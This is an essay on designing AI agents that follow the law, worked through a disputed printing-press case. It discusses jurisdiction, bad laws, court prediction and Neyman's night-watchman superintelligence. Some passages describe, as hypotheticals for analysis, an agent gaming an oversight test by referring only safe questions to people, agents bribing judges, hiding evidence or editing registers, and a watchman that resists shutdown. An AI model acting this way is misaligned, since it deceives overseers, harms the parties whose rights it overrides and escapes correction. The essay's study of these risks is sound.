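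Earlier legal scholars often imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but the code would have all the gaps of a written rule. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems can now read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, search for changes and, in hard cases, consult a lawyer. They would have the law impose duties on agents without giving them rights. They do not insist that agents obey every law, and care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as taking someone else's goods. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), though sympathetic to the idea, call law-following agents only "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

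Their main argument for law over the developer's own values is legitimacy. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and many people concluded that AI companies were building their staff's politics into their products. Laws in a democracy come from elected legislatures and independent courts. People mostly agree on where to find the law and who settles disputes about it, but no court settles disputes about ethics. The argument is strong for title because Clare and Bruno are both innocent, legal systems disagree about which of them to protect, and neither person has any reason to accept a software company's opinion.

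In a discussion under *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an earlier online post about law-following AI, a defender of the idea wrote that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that pursued their own objectives. A critic answered that an AI that did what people want would obey any obviously good law anyway. In the case of the press, an AI can't be guided by what people want, because Bruno and Clare want opposite things.

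*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, surveys research on building AI systems around law. They think designers could draw on the law's content, the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, and legal structures such as an employee's duty to ask for clarification. They regard legal compliance as a minimum for good behaviour, and point out that legislatures and courts update the law, so an agent that follows it doesn't need new instructions when the law changes. For instance, an agent that looked up the law would have stopped applying the Bermondsey Market rule to new sales after Parliament abolished it. They acknowledge, though, that law often lags behind technology, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to far more capable systems by itself.

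Common-law countries also have a procedure, traditionally called interpleader, for someone who holds goods that two people claim and doesn't know who owns them. The holder asks a court to decide between the claimants and then follows its ruling. The agent could therefore act lawfully without working out who owned the press. It would have to recognise that Clare's claim is serious, keep the press and ask the warehouse's managers to go to court.

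### A watchman with a narrow jurisdiction

A far more ambitious plan uses similar ideas to limit a system that no court could control. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, considers what to do if researchers learn to align an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, while rival states are racing to build one. He proposes that the leading powers create an ASI whose only job is to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might threaten its work. It would leave murders and small disputes to the states, so it would not intervene in the case of Bruno's press. The plan is named after the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea.

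The proposal gives the ASI a jurisdiction whose limits someone has to interpret. The major powers would write down the ASI's duties in advance. Where the text was unclear, a panel of people might interpret it as a court interprets a statute, or the ASI might simulate a panel and do what its members would agree on. A real panel can rule against the ASI, but with a simulated one, the ASI itself produces the ruling that is supposed to limit it. Changing the duties would require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman would avoid naming the United States or China in the text, since either might be unimportant in a century.

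The watchman would not honour every agreement about title. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other powers Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. He thinks the treaty would have no force today, because its makers did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving up. The watchman would likewise stop a state that claimed a large part of space through an early bargain.

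The plan treats existing boundaries on Earth differently. A commenter suggests that negotiations there could start from present property rights without war, but sees no such starting point for unclaimed resources. Some of those property rights rest on conquest, such as the American titles the Supreme Court upheld in 1823, so the watchman would protect the results of past force while preventing new force. Neyman accepts that China's support might require an exception for Taiwan, which he would regret.

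Another commenter notes that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, though they could have found some. If they did accept the watchman, they could no longer overrule it, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures fixed when it was created. If its makers had misdescribed its duties, the people who noticed would have to persuade every major power before correcting the mistake. The plan therefore depends on its starting assumption that researchers have already learned to make such a system reliably do what they specified.

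### Which country's law?

An agent that follows the law needs to know whose law to follow. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the system's servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the affected people live. Suppose the warehouse's agent runs on servers in Virginia and a Californian company developed it.

| Where the designers look for the law | Place | Owner under that place's ordinary rules on sales |
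|---|---|---|
| The agent's servers | Virginia | Clare |
| The agent's developer | California | Clare |
| The warehouse, and Clare's home | England | Clare |
| The user's home, and the sale after the theft | Italy | Bruno, if he bought honestly and with proper papers |

Counting countries would favour Clare, but an English court would probably apply Italian law to the Italian sale, as the judge did with Winkworth's carvings. Kolt and colleagues suggest using established rules on conflicts between legal systems, which is better than picking a country by the location of a server. But those rules also differ between countries. Many American courts, for example, weigh each state's interest in the dispute.

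A more precise instruction would be to identify the court that can order the warehouse to hand over the press, and to follow the rules that court would apply, including its rules about foreign law. While the press is in London, that is an English court. But Bruno wants it moved to Turin, and Clare would then probably have to sue in Italy to get it back. Moving the press would change which court decides the dispute, so there is good reason to leave it in London until the dispute is over.

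The warehouse could also try to settle the question by contract. Kolt and colleagues mention agreements that name the applicable law as one source an agent might use. Such an agreement can bind Bruno and the warehouse, but Clare never signed it, and a claim of title also applies to people who haven't signed.

### When the law is bad

The legitimacy argument applies only to law that deserves respect. Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies under the rule of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues speak of the law's legitimacy "in a republic". A 1941 German decree stripped Jews living abroad of their nationality and confiscated their property, so an agent in Berlin that followed German law would have treated the state as the owner of their houses.

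A legal system can sometimes refuse to recognise another's bad laws. In *Oppenheimer v Cattermole*, a 1970s House of Lords case about a German Jewish refugee's nationality, several of the judges said that English courts should refuse to recognise such a decree as law at all. An agent in London that followed English law could therefore reject the confiscation, but this would not have helped anyone whose property was in Berlin.

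An agent also does not have to assist with everything the law permits. O'Keefe and colleagues describe law as a constraint on loyal service but do not claim that it should be the only one. An agent might break no law by declining to appraise furniture from a confiscated house. But some bad laws compel people to act, for example by ordering banks to surrender the accounts of a persecuted group. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should always obey the law, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. If so, the agent needs a moral standard for deciding when to disobey, and its developers have to supply one, which brings back the problem of legitimacy in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

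Inferring the boundaries or deferring to a legal system is not a safe alternative. In Berlin, officials changed the registers to match the decree, and many people went along with the confiscations. An agent that copied common practice or followed the registers would have reached the same conclusion about who owned the property as an agent told to follow the decree.

### When no court has decided

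O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways an AI agent could decide what the law requires when the answer is unclear. It could rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases, but it might then act on a conclusion that no lawyer would accept. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. Prediction does not help with legal questions that are unlikely to reach a court, such as many questions about the rules that bind the executive branch.

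Even an agent that predicts court rulings well has to weigh the harm each mistake would do. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that a court would rule for Bruno. If it sends the press abroad and is wrong, Clare loses £100,000. If it keeps the press and Bruno is the owner, the delay costs him £3,000. Sending the press therefore has an expected cost of £10,000 and keeping it £2,700, so the agent should keep it. Sending has the lower expected cost only if the probability that Bruno owns the press is above about 97 per cent. That threshold would be lower if Clare could easily recover the press from Turin, and higher if money could not compensate her for losing it.

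Designers might learn about an agent's alignment from which questions it refers to people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that readiness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment, because a badly aligned agent loses more when people overrule it. They also note that an agent could defeat the test by asking often about decisions where it expects people to agree with it and rarely about others. An agent that wanted to favour Bruno could send its managers many routine questions and ship the press without asking.

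### An agent that can sway the court

An agent that predicts rulings may be able to influence them. O'Keefe and colleagues mention bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, lying under oath, and persuading the president to grant a pardon. Any of these might save the agent or its user from punishment without making the original act legal. An agent that defined its duty as avoiding an adverse ruling would not distinguish between escaping punishment and acting legally.

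O'Keefe and colleagues reply with an example from American practice. Federal courts sometimes have to apply state law to a question that the state's highest court has not settled. They then predict how that court would rule, which is called an "Erie guess". A federal judge could not properly base that guess on the fact that the state court's deciding judge takes bribes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the same limit for an agent's predictions.

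This works for corruption, but lawful influence is harder to exclude. Suppose Bruno's AI agent thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of winning. It then writes him a legal argument that Clare's solicitor cannot match, and his chance rises to 80 per cent. If the agent now treats Bruno as having a stronger title, it is relying on its own advocacy. Designers could tell it to predict the result as if both sides had equally good lawyers. But the agent's estimate would be hard to check, because there would be no record of such a trial.

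A register needs different protection. If the agent can edit the trade association's register, it can put Bruno's name there and then cite the entry. Offices usually separate duties so that the person who approves a payment cannot also make it, and the warehouse can do the same by letting the agent read the register but not change it. This protects Clare from an ordinary agent, but much less from one that can break into the association's computers or talk a clerk into changing the entry. With such an agent, the designers have to rely on how it treats a false entry that it could create.

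### Learning the law and obeying the courts

The replies to these objections suggest a mixed design, in which the agent learns the law from statutes and judgments and treats court rulings as final. It would read the register, Bruno's possession and the history of sales as evidence. It would identify the court with power over the press, predict its decision, keep the press while the claim was serious, and obey the ruling.

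This agent learns most of what it knows about ownership, including the rules about thieves, honest buyers and foreign sales. Its designers specify where it must look and whom it must obey. Similarly, someone who sets her watch by the station clock has a fixed rule about which clock to trust but learns the time by looking.

The agent could probably also learn which courts other people obey. With enough judgments, it would see that English judges follow statutes and the decisions of higher courts, the practice Hart called the rule of recognition. But a burglar can know all this without accepting the courts' authority. Observation can show the agent that English officials accept that authority, but its training or instructions have to make the agent accept it. The mixed design therefore needs some specification, however much the agent learns.

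That specification can be short, but it also leaves some cases unsettled. In 1968 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Rhodesia, ruled that the government that had declared the colony independent could not make valid law. Later that year, Rhodesia's own High Court accepted that government as lawful and declined to follow the ruling. An agent in Rhodesia instructed only to treat the courts as final would not have known which court to obey.

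The agent also has to learn what it means for a court's ruling to be final. If it learns that the law is whatever the court says, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, a ruling for Bruno makes him the owner by definition, and bribing the judge becomes a way to give him title. It is safer for the agent to learn that a final court can be wrong, because it can then obey a ruling it thinks is mistaken and recognize that a bribed ruling gets the law wrong. But this requires the agent to have opinions about the law and be willing not to act on them.

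Finality also gives courts great power over agents. If one trial judge's interpretation bound every law-following agent in the country, that judge could change millions of decisions in a day. People would press harder to influence such rulings, and an honest mistake would affect every agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. If each judge were right four times in five and their mistakes were independent, the majority of a three-judge panel would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The gain would be smaller if the judges shared a misunderstanding of the technology.

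### What a Searlean would find missing

A follower of Searle could accept everything the mixed agent does with the press and still object that it lacks the right reason for doing it. If "owner" means to the agent only "the person a court would favour", its only reason to respect Clare's title is its prediction of what a court would decide. A neighbour who recognises that the press is hers has a reason to leave it alone even if no court will ever hear of the matter. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a strong motivation to obey the law, which is closer to Searle's view than a henchman's calculation of risk is. But that motivation is to obey the law in general, not to respect Clare's particular claim.

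Searle would probably go further. He argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, so he would deny that the agent accepts or recognises anything. Most transactions do not depend on settling this. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform act under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. On Searle's theory, they can do this because people accept the rule that gives their messages legal effect, whatever happens inside the machines. The disagreement matters more where people cannot check on the agent, because its behaviour then depends on whether something in it guides it as recognising Clare's claim would guide a person.

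### What an equilibrium theorist would find missing

An equilibrium theorist would object that statutes and judgments are an incomplete guide to what people expect. A car that had learned the 65 mph limit from the statute would drive at 65 among cars doing 75, which is legal but surprises other drivers. If the warehouse's agent demanded proof of title before every release, it would hold up thousands of customers whose right to their goods nobody disputes. The mixed design therefore needs to learn from practice when people ordinarily rely on possession, and from the law what to do when a letter like Clare's arrives.

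The theorist would also ask why anyone would choose a law-following agent if a henchman serves its user better. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several incentives, such as making users liable for a henchman's wrongs and letting people cancel contracts it obtained by deception. The government's agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove it follows the law. Suppose a firm earns 10 from lawful trade and a henchman would bring in 3 more by breaking the law. If more than 30 per cent of the firm's lawful earnings come from the government, the refusal costs the firm more than the henchman brings in.

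Private firms would find this harder to arrange among themselves, because a firm that refuses to deal with henchmen also loses trade. Suppose a share *q* of firms use law-following agents, which trade only with one another, and every firm would otherwise trade equally with all the others. A law-following firm earns 10*q*, while a firm with a henchman earns 10(1 − *q*) + 3. Obeying the law pays better only when *q* is above 65 per cent. Below that share, no firm gains by switching alone, even if every firm would prefer a market where everyone's agents obeyed the law.
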